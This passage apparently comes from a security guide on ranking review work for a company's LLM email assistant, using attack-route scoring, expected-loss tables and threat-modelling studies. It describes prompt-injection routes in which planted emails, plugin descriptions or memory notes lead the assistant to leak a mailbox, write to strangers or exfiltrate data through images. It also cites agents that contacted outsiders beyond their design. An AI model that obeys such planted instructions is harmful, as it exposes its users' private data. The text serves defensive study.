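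Jailbreaks may get a similar score. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating them by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The team would learn little about Route A from such a score, since forwarding an email breaks none of the model's safety rules.

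OWASP recommends combining AIVSS with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a number. CISA describes the aim as prioritising fixes by the effect an attack would have on the organisation. In CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the assessor answers questions about exploitation, technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system, and public well-being. The answers lead to a decision of Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

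CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft tree for AI agents from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its introduction is still a placeholder, but the table of decisions is complete. It has three inputs:

- **Exploitation:** none, public proof of concept, or active
- **Agentic impact level:** copilot (needs human oversight and can't run code), specialist (acts with significant autonomy in one domain), or prime mover (has broad autonomy and can direct other systems)
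- **Systemic impact:** contained, significant or critical

The outcomes are defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that "immediate" can mean pausing normal operations, while "defer" means taking no action for now.

All four of the company assistant's tested routes count as having a public proof of concept, because that category includes weaknesses with a well-known method of exploitation. The assistant sends email without asking, so it is classed as a specialist. If the team judges the damage significant for Routes A, C and D and contained for Route B, the table rates A, C and D as out-of-cycle and B as scheduled.

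The tree also shows what would change the decision. If there were reliable reports of criminals using these attacks, routes A, C and D would become immediate. If every action needed the employee's approval, the assistant would count as a copilot and all four routes would be scheduled.

Like AIVSS, the tree doesn't use measured success rates, and it can't separate A, C and D. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* advises assessing the agent's level for the whole system, so every route through the system has the same value for that input. The tree is also cautious, since only one of its 27 combinations leads to "defer", while 19 lead to "out-of-cycle" or "immediate".

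### Chance times loss

The team can use its test results directly by estimating the loss from each route:

expected loss = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × L

The part in square brackets is still the chance of at least one success, but k is now the number of attempts the team expects in a year. L is the loss if at least one attempt succeeds.

The team needs a reason for each number of attempts. An outsider might send 100 emails for Route A before anyone blocks them. For Route D, the team expects 20 planted emails that are each followed by a request to write to the supplier. Employees ask about the forged contract's deadline five times. For Route C, the team assumes its monitoring would catch a changed tool description after one employee request. The losses, in thousands of dollars, are also invented:

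| Route | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mailbox leak | 2% | 100 | 87% | 50 | 43.4 |
| D: planted memory note | 1% | 20 | 18% | 40 | 7.3 |
| C: plugin description | 5% | 1 | 5% | 80 | 4.0 |
| B: forged contract | 10% | 5 | 41% | 5 | 2.0 |

The order is now A, D, C, B, whereas the raw success rates gave B, C, A, D. The forged contract (B) drops from first to last because a successful attack does little damage. The mailbox leak (A) rises to first because the attacker can keep trying.

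### How firm is the order?

Route A's first place is fairly secure. If the attacker could send only eight emails instead of 100, Route A's expected loss would fall to 7.5, still just above Route D's. The loss from a stolen mailbox would have to fall from 50 to about 8 before Route D ranked above Route A. If the attack worked on only half the tasks, as in the earlier example of attempts that aren't independent, Route A's expected loss would be about 25, still the highest.

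Route C's third place is much less certain because it depends on the monitoring catching the changed description after a single request. If a second request got through, the expected loss would be 7.8 and C would rank above D. Without monitoring, one day of employee requests would make a leak almost certain, and the expected loss would be about 80, almost twice Route A's.

The calculation also assumes that someone will try each attack. That is reasonable for an email anyone can send, but Route C requires a dishonest vendor or an attacker who has taken over the vendor's server, so the team can multiply its expected loss by the chance of that happening. With no monitoring and a 5% chance of a hostile vendor in a given year, Route C's expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.994 × 80, or about 4.0. This matches the figure in the table only by coincidence. A 10% chance would put C ahead of D.

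Uncertainty in the test results matters too. Putting the ends of the earlier 95% confidence intervals into the formula gives these ranges:

| Route | Expected loss | Range from the test results alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43.4 | 20 to 50 |
| D | 7.3 | 0.8 to 22 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.6 to 7.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.8 |

The team can be reasonably confident about reviewing Route A first. The order of the other three could easily change, and more testing wouldn't settle it, because the ranges don't include uncertainty about the number of attack attempts or the size of the losses. It would be more useful to spend an afternoon altering the tool description on a test server and checking whether the monitoring detects the change. If it doesn't, Route C may need to be reviewed first.

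### From routes to components

The team next adds up the expected loss on the routes that pass through each component:

| Component | Routes | Expected loss on those routes |
|---|---|---|
| Code that assembles the context | A, B, C, D | 57 |
| Code that carries out tool calls | A, C, D | 55 |
| Mail tool and its permissions | A, D | 51 |
| Memory | D | 7 |
| Document search | B, C | 6 |
| Ticket plugin | C | 4 |

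These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. They measure the loss on the routes through a component, not how much of it a review would prevent. The code that assembles the context has the highest total, but no change there can make the model reliably separate instructions from data. The code that carries out tool calls has the second-highest, and a developer can make it block a message whatever the model outputs.

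The team should therefore start with the part of that code that sends email. The reviewer would find out who the assistant can email, whether that includes people the employee has never contacted, and whether replies and forwarded messages go through the same checks as new ones. Memory would come next, followed by the document search and the ticket plugin.

A review that takes little effort can be done ahead of its place in the order. Route B has the lowest expected loss, but reading the list of people who can edit the contract folder takes a few minutes, so there is no reason to leave it until last. Testing the tool description also takes little effort, and its result could change the whole order.

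Route E, the image leak, has no success rate yet because nobody has tested it. Entering zero would rank it last without any evidence that the attack fails. The route combines a stranger's email, private data and a way to send that data out, so under the structural rule the team should review the display code soon after the mail tool and test the route in the meantime.

### When to cut permissions instead of patching

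The team can patch a mistake in ordinary code, such as when a ticket plugin passes text to a shell. But no patch can guarantee that the model will ignore a planted email, so the team has to cut the assistant's permissions instead.

Under OWASP's numerical test, if the agent's abilities contribute much more to the score than the original CVSS rating does, the team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. In OWASP's example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals, and the assistant's abilities add 5.0 points to a CVSS score of 2.1.

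This test can fail when the CVSS score is already high. In the tool misuse example, the agent's abilities add only 0.5 points to 9.4, which seems to favour a patch. But the attack is still a prompt injection, and the best protection is still to limit the agent's tools. Reducing the factor sum from 9 to 3 would lower the AIVSS score only from 9.9 to 9.6. The benefit would show up properly only if the assessor also recalculated the CVSS score to reflect the smaller damage. A simpler test is to ask whether correcting a specific piece of code would stop the attack:

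| Finding | First response | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin passes text to a shell | Correct the code | Send harmless text containing shell punctuation |
| The plugin's token can delete tickets | Remove the permission | Try to delete a test ticket with the token |
| A planted email makes the assistant write to a stranger | Restrict recipients or require approval | Repeat the attack with new messages, replies and forwards |
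| Guests can edit contracts | Move contracts to a folder the legal team controls | Plant a false date in the old folder and ask about it |
| An email creates a lasting memory note | Show the employee the note before saving it | Send a false fact, then ask about it in a new conversation |

Every restriction makes the assistant somewhat less useful. If employees have to approve each outgoing email, they may start approving without reading, which Meta also warns about. The company could require approval only when the recipient is neither a colleague nor at an address the employee has used before. Employees would see fewer requests, and the reason for each would be clearer.

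### Retesting and revising the threat model

Suppose the company adopts that rule. The model still follows the planted email in 2% of attempts, but the employee now sees the draft first and approves one in 20. Route A's success rate falls to 0.1% per attempt. Route D benefits less, because employees expect to write to the supplier and might approve half the messages to the false address. Its rate falls to 0.5%. The approval rates are invented, but they show how one change can rearrange the list:

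| Route | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43.4 | 4.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The total falls by about three-quarters, from 57 to 15. The remaining routes differ so little that the team should choose the next review mainly by cost, or by which uncertain assumption it can check.

The improvement would be hard to confirm with a retest alone. If the red team repeated Route A 200 times without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding, and the expected loss would be 39. The team would need about 1,900 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that Route A's expected loss had fallen below Route D's original 7.3.

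Reading the code provides evidence the red team can't get from those attempts. A reviewer can confirm that every function that sends email calls the recipient check, and that the application refuses to send if the check itself fails. The red team can then focus on bypassing the check, for example by adding a stranger to the CC line of a message to a colleague. The red team should also measure how often employees approve a planted draft, since the new estimate depends on that rate.

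The team should also update the threat model after each finding. If the reviewer discovers that the assistant can send calendar invitations, the team adds that flow to the diagram and a new route to the list, because an invitation can carry stolen text. If guests turn out to have edit rights, the team corrects the assumption that only employees can write to the shared folders. If the application's refusal stopped most of the attacks, the team records this so that nobody later loosens the permission because of a good test result.

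OWASP recommends reassessing an agent at scheduled reviews, when new attack methods appear, and when its architecture changes, for example with a new tool, model, memory store or outside connection. It also recommends considering how components interact as well as what changed in each.

OWASP also suggests a release gate in which a committee from security, privacy and engineering classifies each agent's risk as high, moderate or low. High-risk agents get deeper review and possibly more red teaming before release. The classification covers the whole agent, so it helps a company decide how much time to spend reviewing the assistant, but the team still needs the ranked routes to decide where to spend it. A practical release condition would be that every route near the top of the ranking has a named owner, a completed review and a retest on the version about to ship.

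## When does this way of directing review mislead?

Under the company assistant's ranking, reviewers start with the code that sends email. This order makes sense only if the team has thought of the worst attacks and the system still behaves as it did during the tests. Even then, several small flaws can combine into a serious one, and developers can block a tested attack without removing its cause.

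### Untested parts look safe

The number of flaws a team finds in a component depends on how many it has and how well the team's tests detect them. Suppose the document search has four serious flaws, and the tests can find three of them. The window where employees approve emails has eight, but the tests can find only one. Based on these results, the team would send its reviewers to the document search, even though the approval window has more serious flaws.

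The available tools do favour some components. For a survey of agent security, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 studies that attacked LLM agents and released code, data or other materials. They also examined 11 benchmarks, most of them from the same studies:

| Part of the system | Benchmarks in the survey |
|---|---|
| Outside text that arrives through tools | InjecAgent (1,054 cases), AgentDojo (629) |
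| Tool descriptions and MCP servers | MCPTox (1,348 cases), MCP Security Bench (2,000) |
| Memory | AgentPoison, and parts of Agent Security Bench and AgentLAB |
| Several agents working together | TAMAS (300 attack tasks) |
| People who approve or supervise actions | None has this as its main subject |
| Software installation and updates | None has this as its main subject |

Of the 22 studies, 16 attacked single agents and only seven tested a defence. Baek and colleagues stress that these counts describe their sample, not the whole field. Requiring public materials may have skewed the sample, since companies that attack their own products often have reasons not to publish the details.

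The lack of tests on human approval matters for the company assistant because the estimated benefit of its new recipient rule assumed that employees would reject 19 out of 20 planted drafts to strangers. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 users, only 2.7% correctly identified the agent-borne threat they faced, and experts in the subject did worse than other users. Checking an email address may well be easier, but the team has no evidence for its figure of 19 out of 20 until it tries planted drafts on real employees.

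An AI red team can also miss ordinary software flaws. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to classes long known from older systems. A team whose tools only send prompts would miss many of these vulnerabilities.

A threat model partly makes up for gaps in adversarial testing because it lists components whether or not anyone has a tool to test them. This helps only if the team records "not tested" separately from "no attack succeeded" and ranks untested parts by exposure and possible damage.

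### Chains of minor flaws

Ranking components separately misleads when an attack needs several flaws at once. Like EchoLeak, Route E depends on four weaknesses: a context that mixes strangers' emails with confidential text, a model that follows instructions in those emails, images that load automatically, and a permitted image service that forwards requests. Together they can leak a mailbox, but all four rank near the bottom if reviewers score each by the damage it does alone. An image that loads automatically, for example, does no harm by itself.

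The same problem arises with an agent's actions. Baek and colleagues point out that an agent can exceed its authority through a series of steps that are each permitted. For example, the company assistant is allowed to read a salary file for a manager and to create tickets, but it shouldn't copy the file into a ticket.

The best remedy is to rank attack routes and then trace them to components, as the company assistant's team did. Reviewers can then judge each component on a route by the loss the whole attack would cause, and look for the step that is easiest to block.

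This way of directing review works only for attack routes that somebody has drawn. Ten components can form 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ordered chains of four. Most match no real flow of data, but nobody could check them all by hand. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) observe that chained attacks usually begin at the edge of a system and suggest analysing it from the outside in. If outsiders can write to only three of the ten components, and three others can do direct harm, 3 × 8 × 7 × 3 = 504 chains lead from the first group to the second. The team can discard most of those by checking which components exchange data.

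### Results that expire

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Baek and colleagues recommend recording the model version and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions, initial memory contents, the state of the environment, how any agents connect, and a trace of what happened. They include memory and environment because the same model and prompt can lead to different actions when these change. The company assistant's test results could therefore become outdated as employees use it, even if no developer changes the code.

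The risk that small changes will affect a result grows quickly. If the assistant changes once a week and each change has a 3% chance of affecting a result, the chance that at least one change has affected it after 26 weeks is 1 − 0.97²⁶, or about 55%.

Repeating 200 attempts on all five routes after every change would take 1,000 attempts. A cheaper check is to make 20 attempts per route and investigate if two or more succeed. For a route with a previous success rate of 2%, the check would perform like this:

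| True success rate now | Chance that the check raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 6% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 93% |

The small check would probably detect that a safeguard had stopped working, but it would usually miss a rise from 2% to 5%, so the team still needs to run a full test from time to time.

Attacks also go out of date. Mindgard's *AI Security is Greater than Model Testing, It's an AppSec Problem* (2025) says that most ready-made jailbreaks are unlikely to work, partly because model providers patch those specific instructions in the next version. Mindgard sells AI security testing and gives no figures, but the warning is reasonable. If an old set of attacks stops working after a model update, the new model may be more resistant in general, or its developers may just have trained it on those attacks.

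### Fixing the attack and leaving its cause

Developers can make the same mistake in their own fixes. Sentry's filter blocked one string, but anyone could still send a false error report with different wording. Baek and colleagues distinguish evidence that a defence stops one version of an attack from evidence that it provides broader security.

A narrow fix also distorts the ranking. If the developers block the exact email that the red team used for Route A, the measured success rate falls to zero and the route drops to the bottom of the list, even though a differently worded email would work as well as before.

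The red team can check whether developers fixed the underlying flaw or only blocked the wording of an attack by writing 20 versions of it, showing the developers ten and keeping the other ten for the retest. If the ten known versions fail but several of the hidden ones work, the developers have fixed only the wording. This method roughly doubles the work of writing attacks, and it is better at exposing a bad fix than at confirming a good one. Even if all ten hidden versions fail when tried once each, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 26%, so a reviewer still has to check the code.

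### Does ranked review find more serious flaws?

No published controlled experiment appears to compare ranked and unranked security review of AI systems. Jedrzejewski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had empirically validated threat modelling methods for LLM applications in industry. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues still described such evaluations as limited. In their trial, seven developers judged the methods from a written report without using them.

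Studies of ordinary software give some idea of how well threat modelling works. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2013), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, asked ten teams of master's students to apply STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that two experts considered applicable. The best team missed two threats out of 55, and the worst missed 52 out of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

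The participants were students, and the experts took their list from STRIDE's catalogue, so some of the missed threats may not have mattered much. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a threat model as complete just because the people who made it feel confident in it.

Switching to a different threat-modelling method may not help much. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises an experiment in which teams that applied STRIDE to interactions did better than teams that applied it to single elements, but there was no significant difference in productivity (correct threats per hour) or precision (the share of reported threats that are correct). In another experiment, attack trees produced more threats than misuse cases (descriptions of how someone might abuse a system), but that difference wasn't significant either. Neither productivity nor precision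 measures how serious the threats are.

Tuma and colleagues came closest to testing whether ranking helps, in a study of four teams at two companies in the vehicle industry. At each company, one team applied STRIDE to every element and set priorities at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets need the most protection and then follow those assets through the system.

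| Company | When the team set priorities | Correct threats | High-priority threats | Hours | High-priority threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (security specialists) | Last | 12 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| A | First | 13 | 8 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| B (security novices) | Last | 40 | 6 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| B | First | 32 | 15 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

Setting priorities first at least doubled the number of high-priority threats found at both companies. But at company B, the team that set priorities first missed two of the six high-priority threats that the other team found. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain part of the result. The researchers devised eSTRIDE themselves and decided which threats counted as high priority, checking unclear cases with the companies. The study covers searching for threats on a diagram, so it doesn't show whether reviewers who follow a ranking find more flaws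 in the finished software.

The teams often disagreed with the researchers about priorities. At company A, the specialists' ratings matched the researchers' 73% of the time, and the researchers raised most of the others, usually from medium to high. At company B, the novices' ratings matched only 32% of the time, and the researchers lowered half of the novices' ratings. Novices' rankings could therefore send reviewers to many minor problems, and specialists' rankings could place some serious problems too low.

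The two teams at each company also found different threats. At company A, the second team found 13 threats, including 6 of the first team's 12. If it also found about half of all the threats, there were about 26, of which the two teams together found 19. The same calculation for company B gives 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91 threats, of which the teams found 58. These estimates assume that the teams searched independently and that all threats were equally easy to find. The two methods led the teams to different threats, which makes the estimates too high, while threats that neither team was likely to notice make them too low.

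Some evidence suggests that testing improves a threat model. *An Evaluation of a Test-Driven Security Risk Analysis Approach* (2019) describes two financial applications in which testing revealed vulnerabilities that the risk assessment had missed. In one of them, the new findings changed the estimated likelihood of several risks. But without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the same effort spent on unranked review would have found as much.

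The closest evidence for AI systems comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026), which used two practice applications with 70 known flaws, including ten in an AI customer-support chat. Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool listed threats that covered 39 of the 70 flaws but none of the ten in the chat. A working version of ThreMoLIA, the tool that Jedrzejewski and colleagues had proposed, covered 65, including all ten.

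ThreMoLIA's total is partly the result of combining two runs on the larger application. The runs covered 54 and 52 of the application's 63 flaws separately, and 58 together. Adamov and colleagues, who developed the tool, used a measure that doesn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by producing a very long list. Such a list would be little help to a team deciding what to review first.

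A proper trial would be practical. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 penetration testers by experience and randomly chose one from each pair to work with an LLM for eight hours while the other worked without one. Researchers could use the same design to compare ranked and unranked lists of components, with participants testing an assistant that has known flaws. Such a trial might still miss a moderate benefit because people's results vary widely. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, the number of correct threats averaged 21, with a standard deviation of 13.8. With that much variation, a trial with 20 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 threats, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Pairing people by experience would reduce the variation.

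### More tests or tighter permissions?

Security practitioners disagree about how to respond to these weaknesses. Mindgard argues for better testing of complete applications, after the developers have done their threat modelling. Willison and OWASP assume that an attacker will fool the model, which implies spending the review time on what the model is allowed to do. The two sides partly agree, however, as Mindgard quotes Willison's point that prompt injection can do little harm in an application with no confidential data and no tools that act on the world.

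The company assistant's invented figures show how much the choice affects the ranking. If every attempt fools the model, the success rate is 100% and the expected loss is simply the loss from a successful attack, in thousands of dollars:

| Route | Using test results | Assuming the model is always fooled | Also allowing for a 5% chance of a hostile vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mailbox leak | 43.4 | 50 | 50 |
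| D: planted memory note | 7.3 | 40 | 40 |
| C: plugin description | 4.0 | 80 | 4 |
| B: forged contract | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |

Route C ranks first if the team assumes the worst about the model, but last if it accounts for how rarely a vendor turns hostile. The team doesn't need a measured success rate, but it does have to judge who is likely to attack and how much harm they would do.

Those who favour permissions are right that a limit in ordinary code can stop attacks nobody has thought of. If the application blocks email to strangers, an attacker can't get around the block by rewording a planted message. Seeing 200 attacks fail, by contrast, is weak evidence that the next wording will fail too.

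Those who favour testing are right that software often doesn't enforce the limits its designers describe. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had a formal threat model and some policy enforcement, but was vulnerable to every attack in the study and had obvious gaps between its security plans and its code. Every agent tested also readily contacted outsiders, although the designs were meant only to reply to messages. Permissions do little about Route B, because the assistant needs to read contracts to answer questions about them.

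The company assistant's team can combine the two approaches by temporarily replacing the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action, such as emailing a stranger, copying a stranger on an email or putting a whole document in a ticket. The script stands in for a model that an attacker fully controls. Because it makes the same requests every time, one run per rule is usually enough to show whether the application blocks the action. The team can save repeated attacks on the real model for harms that permissions can't prevent, such as false answers and drafts that employees approve by mistake.

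### Remedies and their cost

**A team can reserve some review time for low-ranked parts.** If it has ten days for review each month, it could spend two on a component from the bottom of the list. Reviewing six such components in random order, one a month, would take six months. This leaves a fifth less time for the top of the list, but it tests the ranking. If reviewers find serious flaws as often at the bottom as at the top, the ranking isn't working.

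**The review team should bring in outside testers.** At company B in Tuma and colleagues' study, the team that set priorities first found 18 correct threats that the other team missed. Outsiders could add just as much, though they cost money, need time to learn the system and may need access to confidential designs. They should choose their own targets before seeing the ranking, or they are likely to look in the same places as the review team.

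**Retest when something changes.** The team can match the test to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or standing instructions | 20 attempts on every route, followed by a full test of any route that raises an alarm |
| Plugin or tool description | A reading of the new description, and the routes that use the plugin |
| Permission or approval rule | The script that requests forbidden actions |
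| Document source or memory | The list of people who can write to it, and Routes B and D |

Running the attacks takes little effort compared with investigating the alarms. If all five routes still had a 2% success rate, the small check would raise at least one false alarm 27% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵). A company that updates its model every week would have to investigate a false alarm about once a month.

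**Record what nobody has tested.** For the company assistant, the record might begin like this:

| Not tested | Why it matters | When to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether employees notice a planted draft | The estimates for Routes A and D depend on it | Before relying on the approval rule |
| Images in the phone app | It may lack the web version's protection against Route E | Before the next phone release |
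| Calendar invitations | They can carry text to outsiders | Before enabling them |

Writing the record takes little time, but keeping it current takes more. The company should restrict access to it because a list of untested items would help an attacker. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study wanted threat modelling to connect to their ticket system and give each task a clear owner. An untested item is less likely to be forgotten if it is a ticket with a named owner and a date.
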